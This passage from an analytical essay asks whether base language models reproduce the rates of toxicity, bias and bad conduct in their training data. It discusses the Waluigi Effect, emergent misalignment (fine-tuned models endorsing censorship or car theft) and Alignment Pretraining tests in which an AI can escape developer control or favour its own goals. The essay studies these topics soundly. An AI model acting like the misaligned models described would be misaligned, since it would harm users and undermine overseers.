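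### Violence after the word "Muslims"

GPT-3's training corpus isn't public, so nobody outside OpenAI can compare the best-known result about violence with training-data frequencies. Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021), in *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, gave the original GPT-3 the opening "Two Muslims walked into a" and sampled 100 completions at a temperature of 1 without truncation. Words connected with violence appeared in 66% of them, compared with 13–15% when the opening was about Christians. The completions varied in weapon and setting, so GPT-3 wasn't just repeating a few headlines.

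With 100 samples, the 66% has a standard error of about five points, so chance can't explain the gap. The odds of violence are about 12 times as high for Muslims as for Christians. But this contrast contains no information about a tilt, even in principle. If M and C stand for the two openings, the calibration line gives

logit(q_M) − logit(q_C) = b (logit(p_M) − logit(p_C))

The tilt a shifts both rates equally, so it cancels out in the difference. Two models that had learned the same associations would therefore show the same contrast between the two groups, even if only one had a general tilt toward violence.

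Detecting a tilt requires comparing the model's rates with those in its training data. If sentences like these continue violently 66% and 14% of the time in GPT-3's training text, the model is neutral. If the training rates are 54% and 9%, the model tilts towards violence by 0.5, and if they are 76% and 21%, it tilts away from violence by the same amount. All three pairs are plausible for a corpus in which many mentions of Muslims come from news about wars and terrorism.

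Measuring the rate of violence in the training data with the same method would also be difficult. Abid and colleagues drew up their list of violent words by reading 100 of GPT-3's own completions, so the list suits the kinds of violence that GPT-3 writes about. The list would miss a drowning or poisoning described by a human author, which would make the model look more violent than its data. It also includes "shot" and "ax" and allows partial matches, so one GPT-3 completion in which two men order "two shots of vodka" could count as violent. The words also don't distinguish attackers from victims. The completions were still consistently violent when the opening was about two Muslims who walked into a mosque to worship peacefully, but a news report that begins like that may well be about an attack on the worshippers.

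Abid and colleagues also put a short compliment before the opening. Across 50 positive adjectives, the share of violent completions fell from 66% to 46% on average, and with the six best it fell to 20%. "Hard-working" and "luxurious" helped a great deal because they moved the story to another subject, such as an expensive restaurant. Opposites of violence weren't among the best adjectives, and "calm" made little difference. A predictor with strong associations between subjects would behave this way. The result doesn't rule out a lean towards violence as well, since a model with such a lean would also be less violent in a story about a restaurant than in a news report.

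Later studies repeated the test on post-trained models and got inconsistent results. *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2023) found few violent completions and only a weak bias in InstructGPT, but the rate of violent completions increased several-fold when the prompts used names common among followers of each religion. ChatGPT had a much stronger bias. These figures therefore can't replace the missing data on base models.

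Ali, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models*, did measure the training data. They trained small versions of BERT (11 to 110 million parameters) on Wikipedia, on the web corpus CC-100, or on both. BERT fills in blanks instead of continuing a text, so they gave it sentences such as "Muslim people are [blank]" for about 50 identity groups. They used a classifier to score how negative BERT's 20 most likely answers were, and applied the same classifier to sentences about these groups in the two corpora.

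CC-100 was more negative than Wikipedia about almost every group, and the models trained on it gave more negative answers. Negativity also generally increased with model size, which Ali and colleagues attribute to larger models picking up more of the associations in their data. The models therefore rank in the same order as their corpora, but the scores can't be used to test whether the models are negative at the same rate as their training data. The 20 most likely answers aren't a random sample of what a model would write, and sentences that complete "Muslim people are" aren't typical of all sentences that mention Muslims.

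### Moral vocabulary

Researchers often study moral language using moral foundations theory, which traces moral judgements to a few basic concerns, such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Word lists for each concern let them count moral vocabulary across many texts. In *Moral Mimicry* (2023), Simmons applied such lists to continuations by models from the GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and OPT families. The OPT models are base models. The prompts presented the writer as a liberal or a conservative and asked for a moral judgement of a situation. The models tended to use the vocabulary that psychologists associate with the stated political side.

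*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) counts this as one sign that models adapt their justifications to the prompter's apparent identity and have no stable moral framework of their own. A base model has to adapt in this way to predict text neutrally. Liberals and conservatives write differently, so a model that gave both the same moral vocabulary would predict their writing less accurately.

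The result shows that the model's rate moves in the right direction when the context changes, so the slope is above zero. Estimating its size would require measuring how much the vocabulary of liberals and conservatives differs in the training text. Suppose that words about care make up 3% of the model's text when it writes as a liberal and 2% when it writes as a conservative. The model is exaggerating the difference if the corpus rates are 2.6% and 2.3%, and understating it if they are 4% and 1.5%.

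A tilt towards morality would be even harder to find in these counts, because the word lists detect moral topics but not the writer's attitude to them. "Cruel" counts as care vocabulary whether the writer condemns cruelty or enjoys it, so a model could use more moral words than its training data without its continuations being any kinder.

More recent work on political imitation studies opinions rather than vocabulary. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tests how much a model's position changes with a question's wording. Replacing one side's terms with the other's made open-weight models switch sides in 16.9% of matched question pairs, and three closed models in 4.2%. Stating the user's ideology had more influence than hints such as age or education. The closed models are assistants, and post-training could have strengthened or weakened the effect, so the comparison is weak evidence of how closely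 a base model tracks the political text in its corpus.

### Measuring what characters do

None of these studies counts how often characters keep promises, stories end well, or fictional AIs turn against their makers. These rates are closer to what people mean by good and bad behaviour than the shares of swearwords or violent keywords are.

As with toxicity, testing whether moral conduct in continuations tracks the training data would require text kept out of training, in this case stories. The researcher would cut each story just before a character makes a moral choice, such as whether to steal a landlady's savings. The model would then write its own continuation, and readers who don't know which version is the original would record whether the character steals. If characters steal in 10% of 2,000 original stories, the log-odds of theft would have a standard error of about 0.075, so sample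 size is not the main obstacle.

Choosing where to cut the text is harder. If researchers pick scenes because something dramatic happens next, they repeat the mistake of the balanced toxicity prompts. The human continuation must also stop as early as the model's. An author may spend 15 chapters preparing a theft, and if only the human version is long enough to reach it, the model's characters will seem more honest than those in its training data just because its continuation is shorter.

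Fictional AIs need particular care because the data rate depends heavily on the type of text. Suppose AIs turn on their makers in 60% of the science fiction in a corpus and in none of its product manuals. Someone who tests a neutral predictor only with science fiction scenes will get rebellion most of the time, and may wrongly conclude that the model identifies with the AI. The data rate also changes from year to year as people write more about real assistants, and developers can change it deliberately by adding documents about AI to the pretraining data.

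### The positivity of ordinary language

In *Human Language Reveals a Universal Positivity Bias* (2015), Dodds and colleagues collected the most common words in ten languages from sources such as books, news, social media, film subtitles and song lyrics. Native speakers rated how happy each word made them feel on a scale from 1 to 9. Positive words outnumbered negative ones in every collection.

A neutral predictor should reproduce the positive bias of its training text. If a base model's unprompted text is cheerful on the whole, that isn't evidence that the model prefers happiness, because the text should be compared with the average of the corpus rather than the midpoint of the scale. Similarly, mostly decent characters aren't evidence that the model prefers decency if most people in its training text are decent too.

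A model can be more positive than its data without having a tilt. For example, a slope of 1.3, like the one for OLMo and gender, would turn a data rate of 60% into a model rate of 63%.

Positive words are also a loose guide to good conduct. A passage about a swindler laughing with his friends on a sunny beach scores as more positive than one about a nurse sitting with a dying patient, so the positivity of language does not directly estimate how often characters should behave well.

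### Heroes who turn villain

In the influential essay *The Waluigi Effect* (2023), Cleo Nardo predicts that characters in generated text will turn bad increasingly often as the text gets longer, even if the model isn't biased toward villains. The title refers to Luigi's scheming counterpart in Nintendo's games. Nardo was writing about chatbots, but the argument is about next-token prediction, so it also applies to base models.

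Nardo argues that when a text introduces an honest and helpful character, a model has no way to determine whether he is sincere or a villain who is pretending. Friendly behaviour never quite rules out the villain, because a pretender says the same friendly things as a real hero. A single betrayal does reveal him, and stories seldom go on to show that the traitor was honest all along. Nardo concludes that the villain is an attractor, meaning that a simulated hero may turn into him at any moment and will then stay that way.

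The premises are reasonable, but for a calibrated predictor the conclusion doesn't follow. Let s be the suspicion, meaning the probability that the character is a hidden villain, given the text so far. Let h be the chance that a hidden villain betrays someone in the next turn of the story, and assume that a real hero never does. A betrayal then comes with probability sh and raises the suspicion to 1. Otherwise the suspicion falls to s(1 − h) / (1 − sh), because a villain would have had a chance to betray someone and didn't take it. The expected suspicion after the turn is

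sh × 1 + (1 − sh) × s(1 − h) / (1 − sh) = sh + s(1 − h) = s

So on average it doesn't change. Each quiet turn lowers it a little, and these reductions exactly balance the rare jumps to certainty. The same holds over any number of turns, even if h varies from turn to turn.

Suppose that 10% of the apparent heroes in a corpus are hidden villains and that each betrays someone with a chance of 20% a turn. A neutral predictor's stories would then develop like this:

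| Turns | Stories with a betrayal | Suspicion in the other stories | Average suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 8.2% | 10% |
| 5 | 6.7% | 3.5% | 10% |
| 10 | 8.9% | 1.2% | 10% |
| 20 | 9.9% | 0.1% | 10% |

Nardo is right that the share of heroes exposed as villains only grows, and that exposed villains don't change back. But the share levels off at 10%, because that is the probability the model gave to a hidden villain at the start. The other 90% of heroes become steadily more trustworthy. Villains who never slip don't help the argument, because if h is zero, the probability of a hidden villain stays at 10% but the text contains no betrayal.

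Characters can also genuinely change. If 1% of honest characters become corrupt in each chapter and none reform, about 39% will be corrupt after 50 chapters. A neutral predictor should reproduce this decline, so its rate of villainy will rise with length. The tilt is still zero, because the rate rises just as much in the training stories.

The argument would hold if the model were miscalibrated in certain ways. The simplest would be failing to lower the probability that a hero is a traitor after good behaviour. If that probability stayed at 10% after every turn without a betrayal, the model would have a 2% chance of writing a betrayal on each turn. After 50 turns, 64% of its heroes would have turned traitor, and after 100 turns 87%, although only 10% do so in the data. A model that gives too little weight to distant text could make a milder version of this mistake.

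Drift could have a similar effect. Suppose the model's predictions about hidden villains are perfect, but in each turn it has an extra 0.5% chance of accidentally giving an honest hero a sinister line. It then continues the text as if an author had planted the line as a clue. After 100 turns, 39% of the honest heroes would have become villains. Errors in the other direction don't offset these, because exposed villains rarely reform in fiction. This asymmetry, which Nardo describes, turns a small error per turn into a large one over a long story.

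A low sampling temperature, by contrast, works against the effect at first, since at 0.7 a 2% chance of betrayal becomes about 0.4%.

A prompt's opening can also lead a well-calibrated model to produce villains. If the prompt insists at length that a character is incapable of lying, an experienced reader of fiction may expect a twist. The initial probability that the character is secretly a villain might then be 30% instead of 10%, and a neutral predictor would reveal up to 30% of such heroes to be villains. This may surprise people who write glowing descriptions of an honest assistant, but the model would only be following a convention of fiction. If a user keeps hinting that the hero has a dark side, the probability of a villain can rise on average, because the hints are evidence from outside the model's own predictions.

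Transcripts of a friendly character turning hostile can't distinguish these explanations, since people are more likely to share them than uneventful ones. A better test would compare the chance of a first betrayal at each turn in human stories and in the model's continuations. In the example, a neutral predictor's chance falls from 2% in the first turn to 0.7% after five quiet turns and 0.2% after ten. If the human rate falls like this while the model's stays level or rises, simulated heroes turn hostile more often than the training data warrants. The cause could still be either accumulated errors or a preference for villains, but a preference should also raise the rate in the first turn, before errors can accumulate.

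## What happens when the training data are changed

GPT-2 produces more toxic samples than Gopher and was trained on a more toxic corpus. The toxicity of the corpus may not be the reason, because the models also differ in size, length of training and the subject matter of their training text. If researchers train two models the same way and change only the toxic share of the text, any difference beyond the usual variation between training runs must come from that change.

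An experiment like this also gives a direct estimate of the slope. If the change moves the data rate from p₁ to p₂ and the model rate from q₁ to q₂, then

b = (logit(q₂) − logit(q₁)) / (logit(p₂) − logit(p₁))

Suppose that abusive replies rise from 2% to 4% of the data and from 3% to 6% of a model's continuations. Both shares double, so the slope is about 1, even though abusive replies are more common in the continuations than in the data both times. This tilt cancels out, as it did when comparing GPT-3's completions about Muslims and Christians.

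### Further training of GPT-2

Training an existing model on more text is the intervention that requires the least compute. Gehman and colleagues ranked the documents in OpenWebText by toxicity and took about 150,000 from each end, roughly the top and bottom 2%. They trained one copy of the smallest GPT-2 on each set for three passes, then repeated their toxicity tests with the same sampler.

| Further training | Mean toxicity of the documents | Toxicity probability without a prompt | Rate per sample | After non-toxic prompts | After toxic prompts |
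|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.33 | 1.6% | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Least toxic documents | 0.021 | 0.09 | 0.4% | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| Most toxic documents | 0.591 | 0.93 | 10% | 0.77 | 0.96 |

(The rates per sample are conversions from the toxicity probability over 25 samples without a prompt.)

The data clearly caused these changes. Nearly every document in the toxic set scores 0.5 or more, but only 10% of the model's samples do. Most of this gap probably comes from comparing whole documents with short samples that imitate their openings, as in the comparison between GPT-2 and WebText, so it probably doesn't show that the model failed to learn from toxic text or resisted it. The documents' mean score is 0.591, so many are only just toxic, and a short extract from one of these will often score below 0.5. Top-p truncation may lower the rate further.

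The right data rate to compare against would be the share of these documents whose first 20 tokens are toxic. If that share is about 10%, GPT-2 learned its new data perfectly, but if it is 30%, three passes over 150,000 documents weren't enough to replace what the model had learned before.

Whatever the right rate is, the new documents had more influence than their number suggests. WebText has about eight million documents, 4.3% of them toxic. If it had included the 150,000 toxic documents from the beginning, three times each, the odds of a toxic document would have been about 2.3 times as high, but the odds of a toxic sample became seven times as high. The expected increase is even smaller if GPT-2 originally made several passes over WebText. Text used last in training seems to affect a model's output more than its share of the data would predict.

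The model trained on the cleanest documents still had a toxicity probability of 0.59 after toxic prompts. Gehman and colleagues suggest that language models may memorise toxic text, or that toxic examples are more salient and therefore harder to unlearn. A simpler possibility is that very clean documents contain hardly any hostile openings, so the further training almost never penalised GPT-2 for continuing one with hostility and changed those predictions little.

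### Adding 4chan to the pretraining data

Training an existing model further leaves the effects of its original corpus in place. To avoid this, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained billion-parameter models from scratch in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They kept the amount of text from C4, a filtered web corpus, constant and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, in steps from 0% to 25% of the mixture. The mixtures ranged from 20 to 26 billion tokens, and they trained two models on each.

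To measure toxicity, the researchers had the models continue 3,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and 3,000 from ToxiGen, a collection of harmless and hateful statements about minority groups. Perspective scored the continuations, and the results are on a scale from 0 to 100. The base models became more toxic as the share of 4chan text rose, up to 20%. The table shows the results for 0% and 10%, along with the results of attempts to make the models less toxic.

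| Treatment | ToxiGen, 0% 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 0% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Request for respectful text in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

The slope in the first row looks very shallow. Suppose the scores are percentages of toxic continuations, all 4chan text is toxic, and 0.6% of C4 is toxic, as Welbl and colleagues found. Making 4chan text 10% of the data then raises the log-odds of toxicity in the data by about 3.0. The models' log-odds rose by only 0.6 on RealToxicityPrompts and 0.3 on ToxiGen, which gives slopes of about 0.2 and 0.1.

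However, this calculation uses the overall data rate, while the models were responding to particular openings. A neutral predictor's continuation should depend on how likely the opening is to come from 4chan rather than a web page. If people on 4chan end these sentences toxically 60% of the time, and web authors do so 31% of the time, a model that wrote toxic endings 46% of the time would be treating about half of the openings as 4chan posts. That would be correct if such openings were roughly ten times as common on 4chan as on web pages. They might be, since many of the prompts are hostile, but nobody has counted. The experiment therefore establishes the direction of the effect but doesn't give a usable estimate of its slope.

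The other rows show how easily a model's toxicity can be reduced afterwards, which was Li and colleagues' main interest. Steering shifts some of the model's internal activations by a fixed amount, away from a direction associated with toxicity. Steering, preference training and a simple request in the prompt all worked better on the model that had seen 4chan. The researchers argue that a model needs to see enough toxic text to represent toxicity separately from other concepts, and their measurements of the models' activations support this. The benefit for steered models began to shrink once 4chan text made up more than about 10% of the training data.

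The strongest steering reduced the 10% model's toxicity score on ToxiGen to 2.6, but it also made the model worse at predicting ordinary web text, raising its loss from 2.62 to 3.23. Weak steering raised the loss only to 2.65.

This finding is consistent with the first row, because the base model did become more toxic. But toxicity after post-training can fall as the share of toxic training data rises, so estimating the slope from assistants instead of base models could give the wrong sign.

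### Filtering and removing sources

Developers usually change their data in the opposite direction, by removing toxic text. In the largest controlled study of such filtering, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of C4 and the Pile. They removed documents from C4 that scored above a toxicity threshold. The thresholds ranged from 0.95, which removed 2% of the data, to 0.3, which removed 39%. The models trained on the most heavily filtered data generated the least toxic text, but they were also the worst at recognising toxicity, and their average score on question answering was 2.7% below that of a model trained on the unfiltered data.

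At a threshold of 0.5, Longpre and colleagues' filter removed 24% of the data, whereas Welbl and colleagues classed 0.6% of C4 as toxic. Longpre's team used a version of C4 that still contained pages with words from the bad-words list, which must explain some of the difference. Toxic documents were also 2.5 times as long as average, so they make up a larger share of the text than of the documents. The gap is still so large that the two teams probably scored documents differently, and a slope calculated from one team's counts wouldn't apply to the other's.

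Filtering for quality had a less predictable effect. A classifier scored how closely each document resembled sources such as Wikipedia and books. Removing low-scoring documents made the models more toxic, plausibly because toxic documents had higher quality scores than non-toxic ones. Books, for example, are well edited but contain plenty of swearing and sex. But removing the highest-scoring documents also made the models more toxic. If the models' toxicity depended only on the share of toxic text, one filter should have raised it and the other lowered it, unless neither changed that share much.

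Longpre and colleagues also removed one source at a time from the Pile and trained a new model on the rest.

| Source removed | Share of the data | Toxicity after toxic prompts | Toxicity after non-toxic prompts | Toxic continuations of prompts about gender, race and religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 88.9 | 45.4 | 4.6% |
| Books | 6.9% | 87.4 | 43.5 | 4.0% |
| OpenWebText and similar pages | 6.9% | 88.0 | 42.1 | 4.3% |
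| Wikipedia | 2.1% | 89.0 | 49.4 | 4.8% |
| Social media | 1.2% | 85.4 | 47.2 | 4.7% |

Toxicity fell without books, which were the most toxic source. It rose without Wikipedia, which contains little toxic text, but by more than Wikipedia's size would suggest. Removing Wikipedia, 2.1% of the text, can increase the toxic share of the rest by a factor of at most 1.02. If the figures for non-toxic prompts are toxicity probabilities over 25 samples, as seems likely from their size, the odds of a toxic continuation rose by a factor of about 1.13. Wikipedia might have an outsized influence because models learn from it how neutral prose continues. But there was only one model for each missing source, and removing social media raised one toxicity score and lowered another, so variation between training runs could be as large as this effect.

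Removing a source changes the subjects and style of the corpus as well as its toxicity. The Pythia developers made a more precise change by replacing masculine pronouns with feminine ones for the last part of training and leaving the rest of the text alone. The resulting models showed less gender stereotyping on standard tests. This supports a causal effect of pronoun frequencies, though the tests measured which of several sentences or answers a model assigned a higher probability. Estimating how much the models' pronoun use changes with pronoun frequency in the training data would require counting how often they wrote "she" before and after the swap.

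Maini and colleagues' *Safety Pretraining* combined filtering, rewriting pages and adding refusals, so an improvement in the resulting models' safety can't be attributed to a lower rate of harmful text alone.

### Labels on the training text

A developer can also leave toxic documents in the corpus and label them, so that the model learns a separate rate of toxicity for each label. Gehman and colleagues trained a copy of GPT-2 on a random sample of documents, each starting with a marker that classed it as toxic or non-toxic. When they prompted the model with only the non-toxic marker, the probability of at least one toxic output in 25 samples was 0.26. That is about 1.2% per sample, compared with 1.6% for ordinary GPT-2.

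That reduction is small, but a neutral predictor shouldn't show a much larger one. Only 2.1% of OpenWebText's documents are toxic, so a marker that a document is non-toxic rules out very few of them. Suppose that text in the style of the toxic documents is toxic 10% of the time, the rate after further training on such documents, and that other text is toxic 1.2% of the time. The average over the whole corpus is then 1.4%, and the marker should reduce it by only 0.2 percentage points.

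Li and colleagues tested two similar methods, which put either a toxicity score or a sentence such as "This is a non-toxic post" before the training text. The labels roughly halved the toxicity score on ToxiGen, from 41.4 to 22.0 and 19.0, but on RealToxicityPrompts they reduced it only from 31.2 to 28.3 and 30.1. A label for harmless text followed by half of a hostile sentence gives the model conflicting evidence. On RealToxicityPrompts, the half-sentence seems to have outweighed the label, as the prompt did when CTRL received a web sentence after its Wikipedia code.

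### Documents about good and bad AIs

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models behave badly as AIs partly because so much of their training text describes AIs behaving badly. They trained several base models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on another 50 billion tokens in midtraining. The models differed only in the text about AI in their training data.

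The researchers trained one model on the ordinary data. For another, they used a broad blocklist to remove text about AI. This removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, which they replaced by repeating other documents. They trained other models on the ordinary data plus synthetic documents in which an AI faces a difficult choice and behaves either well or badly. These documents included mock research papers, news articles, lectures and science fiction, and made up about 1% of the tokens.

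The test consisted of 4,174 multiple-choice questions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from texts about AI safety. In one of them, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The prompt described the base model as an AI, set out the situation, listed two actions labelled A and B, and ended where the letter of the answer should go. Each result averages eight versions of the prompt, made by combining four layouts with both orders of the answers. The misalignment score is the percentage of questions on which the model picked the bad action.

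The researchers based their synthetic documents on 2,671 questions from articles, essays and podcasts, with an average of about 2,800 good and 2,800 bad documents per question. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

| Change to the data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 39.6% |
| Text about AI removed | 30.9% | 21.7% |
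| Good AIs added throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% |
| Good AIs added in midtraining only | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| Good AIs added at the very end | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Bad AIs added throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% |
| Bad AIs added in midtraining only | 67.2% | 59.8% |
| Bad AIs added at the very end | 73.5% | 67.9% |

When the models were trained on documents about well-behaved AIs throughout, misalignment fell from 45% to 9%. It fell just as steeply on the textbook questions, so the models didn't just memorise answers to particular scenarios. Tice and colleagues call this self-fulfilling alignment, since a model that reads about well-behaved AIs predicts good behaviour when it is told in the prompt that it is an AI.

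### How the scores relate to the share of documents

A change of 1% in the data that moves a score by 36 points sounds far out of proportion. But a neutral predictor should respond to the share of good conduct in relevant text, and most of the corpus is about other things. Let N be the amount of ordinary text in which an AI faces such a choice, and suppose the AI behaves badly in 44.7% of it. Adding an amount S of good examples reduces the rate to

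q = 0.447 N / (N + S)

For q to equal 9.2%, S must be about 3.9 times N. Since S is 1% of the tokens, N would be about 0.25%. That is plausible because little web text describes an AI deciding whether to deceive its developers, even though plenty of it mentions AI. So a proportional response could produce roughly this fall to 9%.

The same formula does not predict the effect of the bad documents. Adding an equal amount of them should raise the rate to (0.447 N + S) / (N + S), or about 89%. The actual rate was 50.8%, and the rate on the textbook questions hardly changed.

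The multiple-choice format may be partly responsible. A model that doesn't understand a question picks the bad action half the time. If the unmodified model guessed on 80% of the questions and chose badly on 23.5% of the others, it would score 44.7%. Its score would then be weak evidence of how AIs behave in its corpus, and part of the fall to 9% would have come from learning to tell which action was good. A stronger model can already tell the actions apart. GPT-5.2 chose the bad one less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would.

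Guessing can't be the whole explanation, because the bad documents had much less effect than the good ones even at the end of training, when the model's score rose well above 50%. In log-odds, the good documents moved that score by −4.5 and the bad ones by +1.2. Ordinary text could account for some of this asymmetry. The good action is usually the honest and cautious one, which people also tend to recommend when they answer questions online. A model that combines what it learned from text about AIs and from advice would be easier to move towards good answers than towards bad ones. The model trained on little text about AI chose the bad action less often than the unmodified one, which fits this explanation. A preference for good conduct would also fit, but would have to be separated from the effect of the advice.

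The timing of the documents mattered more than their number. A model trained on documents about bad AIs throughout saw about 5.5 billion tokens of them, including 500 million in midtraining, and had a misalignment score of 50.8%. A model trained on only the same 500 million in midtraining scored 67.2%, so the extra five billion tokens went with better conduct. Tice and colleagues couldn't explain this. They also found that the first model's misalignment dropped sharply early in midtraining, even though it was still being trained on these documents at the same rate as before. Each condition had only one training run, so the result may not recur, but the number of documents alone clearly doesn't predict the score.

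The kind of document also mattered. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the synthetic documents in midtraining with stories, including old novels rewritten to give the hero a kind AI companion. The stories made up 1–2% of the midtraining text, about the same share as the documents they replaced, but they improved the scores much less. Much of the text in stories is plot and scenery, and a loyal companion in *Huckleberry Finn* is in a very different situation from an AI that could escape its developers' control. The documents that the stories replaced closely resembled the test questions.

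These scores come from choices between two letters, so they don't measure how often a model's stories would have an AI character turn on its makers. A model could pick the right letter every time and still write science fiction in which robots rebel.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In the experiments described so far, the added text resembled what the researchers tested. But training on one kind of bad behavior sometimes changes a model's behavior on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models to write code with security holes, and the models then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. The effect also appeared in a base model.

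Tice and colleagues tested whether good documents in pretraining protect models from becoming broadly misaligned when they are later fine-tuned on harmful advice. They fine-tuned four of their models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. GPT-4o then scored the models' answers to general questions from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, a threshold meant to exclude nonsense. All four models became broadly misaligned after training on any of the three kinds of advice. After training on financial advice, one model said that a ruler of the world should impose absolute censorship. Another, trained on sports advice, recommended car theft as a way to make quick money. The models seem to have had post-training before this fine-tuning, so they are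 less direct evidence about base models than the result of Betley and colleagues.

The financial advice contained nothing about censorship, so the rate for that subject in the training data stayed the same while the model's rate rose. Counts of similar texts therefore can't explain the increase. A neutral predictor could still produce it, because it also has to infer what kind of author is writing, and an author who gives dangerous advice about money is more likely than most to have unpleasant views about other things. Marks and colleagues' persona selection model offers this kind of explanation.

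The inference can be very fast. Suppose that one author in 1,000 is malicious, and that malicious authors are three times as likely as others to write each piece of bad advice. After n independent examples, the odds that the author is malicious are

3ⁿ / 999

After ten examples, the odds that the author is malicious are 59 to 1, or a probability of 98%. From then on, the model should write about every subject as malicious authors do. More examples of bad advice can't raise its rate of harmful continuations much, so the effect depends on how clearly the examples show what kind of author wrote them, and hardly at all on their share of the training data.

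This would also explain why good documents offered no protection. If they made a malicious AI ten times less likely at the start, about two more fine-tuning examples would offset that, and the fine-tuning sets contain far more than two.

Better evidence comes from changing what the bad conduct implies about the author. In one of Betley and colleagues' controls, the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the broad effect disappeared even though the code was just as insecure. Tice and colleagues cite later work on inoculation prompting, in which an instruction in the training text asks for the bad behaviour. This can prevent the behaviour from spreading to other contexts. Both results are what we would expect if the model infers the author's character from the text, because someone who writes insecure code on request needn't be malicious.

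Fine-tuning differs from updating a belief on evidence, though, because it makes whatever parameter changes most easily reduce the loss. Strengthening one general tendency towards harmful answers may be easier than learning hundreds of separate pieces of bad advice. Such a change would have much the same results as a belief about the author, but it could make the models more extreme than an accurate inference would justify. For example, real people who give reckless financial advice don't usually favour absolute censorship, so the fine-tuned models have overshot if they support it much more often than such people do in the training text. None of these experiments measured how often people who give bad advice hold extreme views, so they can't show whether this happened.

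The documents about AI had a narrower effect. They changed answers to questions from a textbook that the synthetic documents didn't cover, but made little difference to the base models' scores on general personality traits such as extraversion and agreeableness. If the models inferred a character from these documents, it was an AI that accepts human oversight, and it didn't extend to everything else a well-behaved character might do.

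### Proportion, direction or character

There is strong evidence that models produce more toxic text when their training data contain more of it, and less when the data contain less. Different teams have found this with different corpora, through further training, training from scratch and filtering. The evidence that documents about AIs shift a model's conduct in the same direction is strong for documents showing good conduct and weaker for those showing bad conduct. There are exceptions to the pattern. For example, two opposite quality filters both raised toxicity.

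We don't yet know whether the continuation rates change in proportion to the training-data rates. Calculating a slope requires the data rate in the context being tested, which none of the experiments measured. A perfectly neutral predictor could produce both the apparent slopes of 0.1 and 0.2 for 4chan text and the fall from 45% to 9%. The weak effect of the bad documents is harder to reconcile with a proportional response, but a multiple-choice test on single training runs isn't enough to rule one out.

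When training on one subject changes a model's continuations on others, the best available explanation is that the model has inferred what kind of character would write the training text. This explanation still involves tracking frequencies, because a model can only infer a character from how traits occur together in its data. The model's continuations then depend on how common each kind of author is in the data, rather than how common each act is.

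An experiment could separate these possibilities by varying how often estate agents lie in the training data. Researchers could add stories to a corpus so that agents lie in 5%, 10%, 20% or 40% of scenes about selling houses, and train several models at each level. They would then measure how often agents lie when the models continue new scenes of this kind. If the models matched the training frequencies, the rates would be close to 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%. If they also inferred that estate agents are dishonest in general, agents would lie more in scenes about their marriages or taxes. That increase should be smaller when the added stories give the agents a good reason to lie, such as protecting a tenant from a violent husband.

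## Tests for a preference of the model itself

A base model imitates authors and characters, whose likes and dislikes come from its training data. A preference of the model itself would be a tendency to favor certain outcomes whichever author or character it is imitating. The debate over whether base models have such a preference is mostly theoretical, though a few experiments are relevant.

### The case for a neutral simulator

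The view that base models have no preferences is often expressed in terms of simulation. Marks and colleagues credit the idea to several earlier writers, including the pseudonymous author janus, who developed it in 2022. On this view, a base model resembles the laws of physics, which determine how a murderer, a nurse and a thunderstorm will behave without favoring any of them. In a discussion of *the void* (2025), an essay about the characters that AI assistants play, its pseudonymous author nostalgebraist makes the same distinction between the model, which is the simulator, and the character it simulates.

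The best argument for this view is that next-token training gives a model no practice in bringing anything about. The model's predictions never become part of the training text, so it can't lower its loss by making the rest of a story kinder or easier to predict. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a chess program's moves change the positions it faces later, and training rewards moves that lead to wins, so the program can acquire something like an aim. The people in the corpus also want opposite things, so no single aim would help the model predict them all.

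This argument shows that training doesn't reward a preference, but it doesn't rule one out. A preference that rarely affected the predictions would increase the loss very little, so training might never remove it.

Cao and colleagues found that base models become more uncertain as they generate text, while their loss on human text stays level or falls. This is some evidence against the view that a base model is an agent whose only aim is to predict well. Such an agent would have a reason to write text that is easy to predict, since its next prediction depends on what it has just written. Learning errors could hide a weak aim of this kind, but a strong one should have made the models' text more predictable.

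### The case for a hidden agent

People who hold the opposing view often picture the model as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories, wearing a friendly mask. The mask usually stands for the assistant and the shoggoth for the model that performs it. Marks and colleagues mention in a footnote that some people extend the image to base models and regard even the neutral predictor as a mask. They call this view especially extreme and don't discuss it further.

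Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a more careful argument in *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine an actress who learns to predict each of the drunks in a particular bar. She doesn't get drunk herself, and if she did, she would mix up the customers and her predictions would get worse. They argue that a model can likewise learn to predict angry or kind people without becoming angry or kind.

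Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people can predict anger by imagining being angry themselves because human brains are built alike, so one person can use her own brain as a template for another's. This is their reply to the objection that a language model might predict people the same way. They say a model begins training with nothing in common with the people it has to predict, and conclude that whatever lies behind the model's humanlike behavior is unknown and not very human.

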